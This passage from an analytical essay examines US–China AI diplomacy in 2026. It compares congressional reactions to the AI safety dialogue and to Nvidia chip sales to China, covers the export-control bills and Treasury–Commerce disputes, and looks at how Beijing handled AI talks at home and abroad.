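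Republicans had less to say about the talks. Senator Steve Daines of Montana praised Trump and Xi for working constructively, according to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026). He noted that Bessent had discussed AI with his Chinese counterpart and said the United States had to keep its lead in AI. Daines is only one senator, however, and he was praising the summit as a whole. The Democrat Ron Wyden accused Trump of "giving away the store to China", but his complaints were about farm exports and minerals. He did not call the AI talks a giveaway, though he had an obvious chance to do so.

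The November statement on military AI seems to have caused even less argument. AsiaOne reported that Bessent told CNBC the statement had nothing to do with competition between the two countries, and that American laboratories still needed to stay ahead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The report quoted nobody in Congress as objecting. VOA quoted one legislator, the Democrat Yassamin Ansari, but she was responding to an essay by Meta's chief AI officer, and she wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development. A few news reports can't establish that nobody objected, especially in a week when Congress was preoccupied with Nvidia. There was also very little to object to, since neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

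### How Congress turned against the chip sales

Trump's administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision that July. Later that year, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, championed the Gain AI Act, which would have let American companies buy advanced AI chips before any went to China. Supporters wanted to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Nvidia led a successful lobbying campaign, with White House support, to remove it from the bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

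In December 2025, Trump went further and allowed approved Chinese customers to buy the more powerful H200, with the US government to receive a 25 percent fee. The following month, the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would refuse such sales and began to consider each application on its merits, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee responded in January 2026 by voting 42–2 to advance the AI Overwatch Act. As introduced, the bill would have required the Commerce Department to notify Congress 30 days before approving certain sales, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Congress could then have blocked a sale by passing a joint resolution. Trump could have vetoed the resolution, so opponents of a sale would in practice have needed two-thirds of both chambers, as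 opponents of the Iran nuclear deal did.

In September, Senate Democrats used Xi's visit to attack Trump over chips. On the day Cantwell and her colleagues sent their letter asking Trump to negotiate with China on AI safety, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, said that Trump was "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race", as quoted in Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Anyone who wants AI to develop more slowly can consistently support safety talks and oppose chip sales, because chips help China develop AI faster. The White House replied that the same Democrats had done nothing while Biden let technology flow to China.

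Pressure rose sharply after 29 October, when the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, was a Chinese intelligence asset close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. China denied the spying allegation. Megaspeed, which was already under investigation over whether it had helped restricted chips reach China, said there was no evidence that it had. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Huang resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after Trump lobbied Nvidia's board.

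On 19 November, while Trump was meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the government's confidential licensing records. They showed that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 of them, or about 26 percent. Mathur lists some of the buyers in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*.

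The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of firms it says have links to the Chinese military. Together they account for 272,000 chips, or 31 percent of the total. Chris McGuire, who had warned that China was close behind in AI, called that share "astonishing" and questioned whether the department had seriously reviewed the security risks.

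But China had received hardly any of these chips. The records listed the orders as not shipped. A Commerce official told the committee in July that deliveries had begun but were very few, and Nvidia later stopped them. So the concession hurt Trump politically even though it had barely helped China. Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican and former chair of the committee, nevertheless told Fox News that "we are arming China by selling these chips", according to RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). Legislators seem to have reacted to what the administration had been willing to sell.

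### What the bills would do

Congressional leaders have agreed to put three bills on chips into the final defence bill.

| Bill | Leading sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Banks (Republican) and Elizabeth Warren (Democrat) | Ban sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, and restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad |
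| Chip Security Act | Tom Cotton (Republican) | Require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad |
| Match Act | Pete Ricketts (Republican) and Schumer (Democrat) | Press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and apply American controls to their companies if they refuse |

On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bills needed, according to Eastland's unnamed sources. Negotiators had softened the Match Act so that foreign companies could still service restricted machines in China with American permission. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century, and Trump had to decide whether to sign it.

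The AI Overwatch Act would be only a limited defeat for Trump, because it would mainly stop him from changing his mind. Eastland describes a ban on chips above the H200, and Trump has often said that China should not get Blackwell chips. Lau and colleagues describe an earlier draft as a permanent ban, while Eastland reports one lasting at least 18 months. In either case, a president would need Congress to change the law before selling Blackwell chips during the ban.

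By Schelling's argument about tied hands, a law against selling Blackwell chips to China could help Trump in negotiations. If Xi asked for them in Miami, Trump could truthfully answer that the law forbade the sale. But he would also lose something he could offer in return for Chinese restraint.

Congress already wanted tougher rules before the Nvidia affair. The House committee had approved the AI Overwatch Act nine months before the story broke, and had approved a version of the Chip Security Act in March by 42–0. Senate Republicans had agreed before Xi's September visit to include some of the restrictions in a package of amendments to the defence bill. The affair could still explain why the bills survived the final negotiations, since having supporters had not kept the Gain AI Act from being dropped at that stage in 2025. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to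 Go After Chip Export Controls* reported in late November that a bill might have enough votes to override a veto. Facing that much support and imminent hearings on Nvidia, the White House may have decided that lobbying against the bills was hopeless.

### Parties, committees and companies

Democrats had a partisan reason to attack the sales, since they could accuse a Republican president of weakness towards China and criticise his friendship with a billionaire. After winning both chambers in November, they promised to investigate the administration and Nvidia. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House in January, appealed to "traditional Republicans" to support export controls (Parks (2026), in *Jeffries wants NDAA to include ‘ironclad export control’ with Jensen Huang back*).

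The Republican attacks are harder to explain, because Trump's reputation as a hawk should have protected him. But a hawk's support for a deal reassures people only if he has no other motive for it. The fee brought the government money, and Huang, who had lobbied Trump for months, was his ally. A Republican senator could therefore doubt that Trump had approved the sales because they were safe.

Members of Congress with a special interest in the subject could also use their committees to do more about chip sales than about AI talks, even if they disliked both equally. Export control law let Mast publish the licensing records, and Scott's committee questioned Huang on television. The talks did not need a committee's approval, and no company needed a licence for them.

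Among companies, chipmakers had the most to lose from tighter rules, though less than the controversy might suggest. H200 sales to China made up under 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Roll Call. But Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion in the region from less advanced chips in the three months to October, and it feared permanently losing a huge market to Chinese competitors.

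An industry group whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google asked congressional leaders in September to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defence bill. It argued that tracking would make foreign customers think American products "cannot be trusted", a claim similar to one China's internet regulator had made about the H20. Nvidia then partly conceded, announcing shortly before Huang testified that certain cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its software for tracking where chips are.

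AI developers were divided over the bills. Axios reported that Anthropic was the notable exception to the industry's lobbying against them. Companies that build models compete with Chinese laboratories and would generally gain if those laboratories had fewer chips, whereas chipmakers want to sell to them. But OpenAI and Google belong to the group that lobbied against the tracking bill, so competition with Chinese laboratories does not by itself determine a developer's position.

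### Treasury against Commerce

The administration was divided too. On 13 November, Bessent complained on television that the Treasury, the State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted restrictions on Megaspeed for months. He said the decision belonged to the Commerce Department, which "has the pen", according to The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026). The New York Times had reported a day earlier that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had resisted tighter limits on Nvidia's sales. The White House said Trump had complete confidence in Lutnick, according to Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay*.

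Bessent also said Trump had made clear that China should get no Nvidia chips above a certain level. Accounts differ on whether Bessent named the H100 or the A100, but both are less capable than the H200, which Trump had agreed to sell. A week later, Bessent described the H200 as the limit. Congress and China could hardly have known what the policy was if Trump's own treasury secretary could not state it consistently.

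The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export controls, released its new rule days after Bessent's interview. BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual admission for an agency to make about its own regulation. Under the rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that the threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Earlier in the year, the department had approved the sale of 200 times as many chips to Tencent alone.

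A US rule that took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi, adds licence requirements for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre that already has the chips can also need permission if it starts renting them to Chinese companies. On 23 November, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its list of restricted firms.

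Saunders's account of elite constraint fits these events well. Officials who had been losing an argument inside the administration won it once a scandal made their opponents look careless, and voters played no visible part. Bessent was both the main critic of the Commerce Department and Trump's chief negotiator with China, so his record on chips gave him an answer to anyone who called the AI talks soft, much as extra defence spending helped Obama defend New START.

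### Negotiated limits or only dialogue

Analysts disagree about how much the talks should attempt. McGuire wants the United States to negotiate safety agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development and place "modest constraints" on American development. He also wants tighter chip controls, which he thinks are compatible with such agreements. Paul Triolo expects the talks to fall short of arms control, but thinks the governments could agree on red lines for issues such as AI cyberattacks and the theft of models.

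In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that both proposals are too ambitious. They want technical experts from the two governments to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, without either side giving anything up in return for the other's actions. They borrow the word "parallel" from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment to describe countries that take similar precautions for their own reasons. Their model is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. In their view, the two leaders negotiated when and where to announce it, but each would have kept humans in control anyway. Limits might come later, once the two sides trust each other more.

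Dialogue of this kind would be easy to defend at home because it contains no concessions for opponents to attack. But without concessions, it would do little about risks that arise from competition. If American and Chinese companies both cut safety tests short for fear of falling behind, better testing methods won't remove that fear. Only an agreement that slowed both sides could do that, and it would need domestic approval that dialogue doesn't. Cantwell and her colleagues are closer to McGuire on this question, since verification makes sense only if there is a commitment to verify.

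McGuire, MacCarthy and Schonander all want to keep chip controls out of the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander oppose offering China better chips in exchange for limits on its open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Keeping the subjects apart protects the talks from the anger over chips, but it also prevents Washington from offering the concession Beijing might value most.

### Why the talks may have escaped attack

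The comparison is less clean than it first appears, because the talks and the chip sales differ in several ways at once.

| | AI talks | Chip sales |
|---|---|---|
| What the United States gave up | Almost nothing | Part of its advantage in computing power |
| What China gained | Discussions, an incident channel and a shared statement | Permission to buy 879,868 chips, few of which arrived |
| How visible it was | The White House announced the dialogue and channel | The policy was public, but most buyers and quantities were secret until November 2026 |
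| Who could earn money from it | Nobody directly | Nvidia, AMD and the US government |
| Reaction in Congress | Little criticism, and a request for more | Attacks from both parties, hearings and bills |

Visibility alone can't explain why the chip sales drew more criticism than the dialogue. Trump announced the dialogue at a summit in front of the international press, while officials approved individual chip sales in private. Publicity did add to the criticism of the sales, because Mast's figures gave opponents names and numbers they had lacked in December 2025.

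The talks probably escaped attack because they required no concessions from the United States. We therefore can't conclude that Congress would accept AI arms control, which would require them.

A better test would be a concession that improved safety but also gave China something valuable. One possible concession of this kind came up in 2026, when a Chinese think tank asked for access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find unknown weaknesses in software. Chinese hospitals and banks could have used it to repair their systems. Anthropic refused, and in June the US government also restricted foreign access to the model. Triolo called giving Chinese institutions access to the latest American models for defence "politically radioactive". That is one analyst's judgement, and the model could also have helped Chinese hackers. Still, the remark suggests that a safety purpose would not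 politically protect a president who appeared to be strengthening China.

A mutual limit on computing power would not closely resemble either the talks or the chip sales. It would cost American companies money and might narrow the American lead, but it would take computing power away from China too. Legislators who attacked the chip sales for speeding up China's progress might support such a limit. Others might oppose it because they expect China to cheat, and the dispute over Nvidia doesn't show how many legislators hold that view.

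### Unwilling or constrained?

Trump himself opposes slowing AI down. In Shenzhen he said that the United States rejected "anything to control or stifle" the technology, which he called "almost completely good". Given that view, he would refuse a limit even if Congress supported one, so his avoidance of limits does not show that he feared a reaction like the one over chips.

Suppose a president signs a limit on computing power only if its value to him is greater than the political penalty. The numbers below are invented.

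| President | Value of the limit to him | Signs if the penalty is 10? | Signs if the penalty falls to 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | −5 | No | No |
| Constrained | 5 | No | Yes |

While the penalty stays at 10, both presidents refuse, so their actions don't distinguish them. The most useful evidence comes from cases where the penalty is unusually high or low, because they act differently only when it changes.

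Domestic AI rules help show whether Trump is unwilling to limit AI or only afraid of voters, because they involve no concession to China. A large majority of Americans told Quinnipiac in September that they wanted independent safety standards even if AI slowed down. If only fear of voters were holding Trump back, he would probably accept limits at home. His continued opposition suggests that he is unwilling, though AI companies could be constraining him even on a popular policy, and he may think that any American limit helps China. The senators' letter is weaker evidence of the same thing. Cantwell and her colleagues offered him political cover for a formal agreement, and he settled for a dialogue, but support from Democrats might not have made up for anger among his own voters.

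There is more reason to call Trump constrained on chips. He wanted to sell some, since he approved the H200 despite criticism from hawks and his White House had helped to defeat the Gain AI Act. His administration tightened the rules when opposition grew in November 2026, as one would expect if he still favored sales but faced a higher political penalty for them. The allegations about Megaspeed might instead have persuaded him that the controls were leaking, in which case the new rule was a response to evidence rather than to pressure. The H200 also remained on sale in principle, so the pressure had less effect than the headlines implied.

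Trump's handling of the defence bill could provide more evidence. If he vetoes it over the chip provisions, or officials describe a lobbying effort that failed, Congress will have forced limits on him. If he signs without a fight, he may have agreed with the bills or known he would lose.

The political penalties will change again when the new Congress begins in January 2027. Democrats will control both chambers, so a president who wanted limits on AI would have more allies than before, while one who wanted to sell chips would face more hearings. Trump also has less reason to fear voters because he can't run for president again. If he then begins to seek limits, domestic politics probably held him back earlier. If he still refuses, it becomes more likely that he is simply unwilling, and a successor who favoured limits would be a better test of what Congress would allow.

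Private records would be more direct evidence. They might show that the White House dropped an official's draft limit on computing power because the Senate would not accept it, or that Trump rejected the idea before anyone mentioned the Senate. Historians have such records for Kennedy and the Jupiter missiles. They would have to read Trump's carefully, because a president who doesn't want an agreement can tell his staff and Xi that Congress is to blame.

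## How Beijing has handled AI talks at home and abroad

Any disagreements among China's leaders stay private, whereas Washington argued over chips in hearings, leaks and television interviews. Outsiders have to infer what constrains China's leaders from how Chinese negotiators behave, what Chinese experts publish and what the government chooses to announce.

### What Chinese officials did in Geneva

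The best-known evidence that China has limited AI talks comes from the Geneva meeting of May 2024. According to The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026), China sent political officials who refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its controls on advanced chips. The magazine published this account two years after the talks and attributed it to unnamed people familiar with them.

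Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, gives a milder account in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He writes that the Americans sent technical experts who outlined the greatest shared risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He wants tighter controls and talks that exclude them, so this account suits his argument, though it may still be true.

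Accounts from May 2024 fit McGuire's version better than The Economist's. In a statement quoted by RSIS (2024), a Singapore research school, China said it had "expressed a stern stance" on American restrictions, which is a complaint rather than a condition. The White House called the discussions "candid and constructive", according to Keaten and Chan's *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (2024). The Chinese foreign ministry said the two sides had exchanged views on AI's risks, according to Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). But neither government had much reason to admit that the other had refused to talk.

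China's delegation also included officials from outside the diplomatic service. Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led it. But the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists four Chinese bodies with technical or economic duties, including the science ministry and the internet regulator that later summoned Nvidia over the H20. Their officials may not have been technical experts, or they may have stayed quiet while Yang spoke.

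The Americans also had a fixed position. A US official said before the talks that technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation", according to the South China Morning Post (2024). If Beijing did make lifting chip controls a condition, it was asking for something Washington had already ruled out.

Six months later, Xi affirmed human control over nuclear weapons while the chip controls were still in force, so any such condition did not cover every agreement on AI. The nuclear statement did not slow Chinese AI, and Beijing might still apply a condition to an agreement that did. McGuire calls nuclear weapons "likely a class of one" because he thinks neither country would willingly give up AI's advantages in any other military field. He wrote this before the Shenzhen understanding on major military actions, which would prove him partly wrong if China confirmed it.

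### Why Chinese strategists distrust arms control

McGuire writes that leading strategists in China's People's Liberation Army have described arms control as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages. They have also said that Soviet concessions to the United States weakened the Soviet Union's strategic position and contributed to its decline. He does not name the strategists, so it is hard to judge how many officers agree with them.

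A strategist could cite Gorbachev's lopsided cuts under the INF Treaty as an example of concessions leading to decline, although the loss of Eastern Europe did far more to weaken Moscow. Chinese officers may still believe that such concessions lead to decline, and would then see a lopsided AI agreement as the start of one.

Tong Zhao, a nuclear arms control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Economist that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior counterpart. In the 19th century, foreign powers imposed what Chinese people call the "unequal treaties" on China, and Zhao thinks this history makes officials wary of deals that could slow the country's development or lock it into second-tier status.

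Zhao's point raises a problem for McGuire, who wants to tighten chip controls until the American lead grows from about eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He expects Beijing to negotiate seriously once it fears American AI. But officials who distrust agreements with a stronger power may become more suspicious as the gap widens. McGuire notes that Washington and Moscow signed their first crisis-communication and nuclear-testing agreements within nine months of the Cuban missile crisis, but that crisis frightened both governments, and his policy is meant to frighten only Beijing.

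Other Chinese commentators suspect that American talk of safety is a way to hold China back. Some fear that sharing safety data is a ruse to obtain Chinese technology, according to The Economist. In 2024, an expert named Li told Global Times that the United States tends to weaponise AI to keep its advantage and suppress China's development. By July 2026, state media and commentators were saying that Washington had sought AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). This account makes the talks easier to defend in China because it presents the United States as the side that needed them.

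The leadership has also committed to technological self-reliance. Wang (2026) recounts in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* that it set a goal in 2017 of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and that Xi urged officials in 2025 to mobilise national resources to apply AI across the economy. A cap on computing power would conflict with both aims. McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, so a cap at current levels would stop it from catching up.

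Self-reliance may also make American chips less useful as a bargaining tool. Bessent cited self-reliance to explain why China had ordered so few H200s. He had an interest in playing down the sales, and the licence applications suggest that Chinese companies wanted the chips more than he implied. But Beijing may value an offer of chips less than those companies do.

### Chinese experts who favour cooperation

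Some prominent Chinese experts want limits on AI. In April 2026, Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, told an audience at the US Capitol that "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". According to The Economist, he and Yi Zeng, who heads Beijing's AI safety institute, called for global efforts to regulate AI and even slow it down. Chinese diplomats have also floated a pause. In May 2026, Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) welcomed the Beijing summit for treating AI more pragmatically.

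Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, thinks Chinese statements of concern are performative and serve "to make the Americans look bad". Beijing can propose a pause at little risk if it expects Washington to refuse. Xue and Yi may still be sincere. Their speeches in Washington show that Beijing lets well-connected experts argue for slowing AI in front of foreigners, but not that Xi listens to them.

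Diao Daming, a scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, similarly told a Chinese audience after the September summit that China and the United States had the ability and the responsibility to manage the pace and direction of AI development. His remarks appeared in *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵* (2026), a China Media Group state radio commentary. Managing the pace could mean slowing down, and state radio broadcast the remark without apparent concern. Diao also said the dialogue would give global AI governance "dual-engine" leadership, which flatters China by presenting it as one of two leaders.

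### Two accounts of the same summits

Each government published its own account of the September summit, and neither account of the Shenzhen meeting in November quite matches the other.

| Subject | Washington's account | Beijing's account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology, September | "Super intelligence", which the leaders had agreed to use | "Artificial intelligence" |
| Trade, September | Tariff cuts, Chinese coal purchases and rare earths | Tariff cuts, but no coal or rare earths in the list of results |
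| Taiwan, September | No mention in the fact sheet | In the report of Xi's remarks, but not in the list of results |
| Military AI, November | Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved | No mention |
| Wider AI risks, November | Trump said both leaders wanted some limits | Xi said AI must stay under human control |

In September, Beijing treated AI as a minor success. Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), published in Chinese, lists AI seventh of eight results, between arrests of drug suspects and a pair of pandas for a zoo in Atlanta. Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", appears neither there nor in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the agency's English bulletin for foreign readers. In November, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026) used the term, but only when reporting that Trump wanted to cooperate on it. Chinese officials may have wanted to avoid both annoying Trump and seeming to take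 instructions from him.

The White House wrote its fact sheet for Americans who would vote in November. According to The Korea Times, it announced that China planned to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028, and that Trump had urged Xi to produce more refined fuel at a time of high energy prices. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, reassured opponents of regulation that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

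Beijing stressed China's status. According to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*, Xi said at the White House that both countries were "leading nations" in AI. The statement could appeal to the many Chinese people who expect the United States to treat their country as an equal.

Both governments said their relationship should rest on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", but "reciprocity" has different connotations for each audience. Trump uses "reciprocal" for tariffs that match another country's. The Chinese word, *duideng*, also suggests equal status. Diao told state radio listeners that the term meant one side could not have all the rights while the other had all the obligations.

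The accounts of November differ more importantly over the understanding on military AI. Bessent called it one of the trip's major achievements, according to Reuters, but Xinhua's Chinese account does not mention it. In that account, Xi's one sentence on AI comes at the end of his remarks, after Taiwan, trade, drugs, deportations and fraud. Xinhua names four senior officials who attended, none of them a military officer, although its list may be incomplete.

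Beijing seems unlikely to have left out military AI because it feared the public, since lethal weapons without human control are unpopular in China too and Beijing was willing to publish the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. The PLA could be the reason, because it wants AI to speed up its decisions and a rule covering all major operations would affect far more officers than one about nuclear launches. But Bessent may have described a loose conversation as an agreement, in which case Beijing had little to publish. According to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought at least minimal limits were good but had not discussed definitions.

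### How Chinese media covered the agreements

Chinese media generally presented the AI agreements as modest good news. The business magazine Caixin put the incident channel in its headline about the September results. Global Times (2026), a Party-run tabloid with a nationalist reputation, mentioned AI in one sentence, a paraphrase of Xi, in its report on Shenzhen. Neither of the two scholars it quoted, Wu Xinbo and He Weiwen, objected to the understanding on AI.

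He Weiwen objected to the chip rules Washington had issued three days earlier and said the United States needed to address the harm it had done. The foreign ministry called the rules a typical case of economic coercion. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the day before Xi greeted Trump at the airport, according to CNN's *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実*. Beijing could therefore sound tough on chips while talking about AI safety, much as Weiss and Dafoe's experiments on bluster would suggest.

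### Reading silence in a censored press

The lack of nationalist criticism would be more informative if people in China could publish it freely. Wang, a human rights researcher, says censors have removed articles that urged the government to allow foreign AI tools or asked whether China was becoming an "AI island". When the law professor Lao Dongyan warned about state surveillance, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. Xi's government has also dismantled most of the independent groups that might turn private worries about AI into public pressure.

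Wang notes that censors still allow people to discuss job losses and scams, especially if they present their concerns as being about responsible governance. Her examples involve critics of surveillance and technological isolation rather than nationalists who think Beijing is too soft, so they don't show how censors would treat criticism of the AI talks.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thinks Chinese nationalists are equally likely to accept an AI agreement or resent it. She would see no criticism 95 percent of the time if they accept it and 80 percent of the time if they resent it, because censors would remove most criticism. If she sees none, she should lower her estimate of the chance of resentment only from 50 to about 46 percent (0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.95)). In a country with a free press, where she would miss widespread resentment only 10 percent of the time, she should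 lower it to about 10 percent (0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.95)).

Disagreements inside the leadership are even harder to see. The two main accounts of the Politburo's 1999 argument over Zhu Rongji's trade offer still conflict, and no comparable account of a leadership debate on AI seems to have appeared. Xi said in Shenzhen that communication between the two countries' teams had to "keep up" with the presidents' agreements. He may have been criticizing Chinese officials for stalling, or he may have meant the Americans.

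### Constraint or bargaining position

Public anger is the weakest explanation for Beijing's caution on AI. If Chinese leaders wanted Washington to believe that nationalists limited what they could concede, they could let nationalists attack the talks, as Weiss found they had let protesters march in 1999. Instead, state media welcomed the dialogue, and officials blamed the difficulties on American restrictions rather than Chinese opinion. But the agreements gave nationalists little to resent, so we can't infer from Beijing's handling of them how people would react to American inspectors.

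Pressure from elites is more plausible, because the PLA and the ministries responsible for self-reliance would lose from a serious limit. But Xi may share the strategists' distrust of arms control. If he does, they aren't constraining him, and an agreement would fail even with the military's support.

Beijing's approach to American chip controls looks more like bargaining. Chinese officials pressed for their removal in Geneva, then made a commitment on nuclear weapons while the controls were still in place. In 2025 Trump allowed sales of the H20 and then the H200 to China, and in May 2026 Beijing agreed to a new dialogue. The order of events fits an exchange, but Beijing may also have agreed out of fear. Anthropic had announced its Mythos model in April, and according to The Economist, Chinese state media were sceptical at first but came to describe its "unprecedented cyber-attack capabilities".

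China has withdrawn from talks to show displeasure before. In 2022, it ended climate discussions with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. Beijing may also have cancelled the November round of the AI dialogue to protest the new chip rules, although nobody appears to have reported a cancellation and Xi himself still raised AI with Trump.

A Chinese negotiator can sincerely believe that arms control is a trap and still exaggerate that belief to get chips. Washington could learn more by offering to ease chip controls in exchange for a verified limit on computing power. If Beijing refuses even a generous offer, the controls are probably not the main obstacle. No president is likely to try this while Congress is preparing to restrict chip sales by law.
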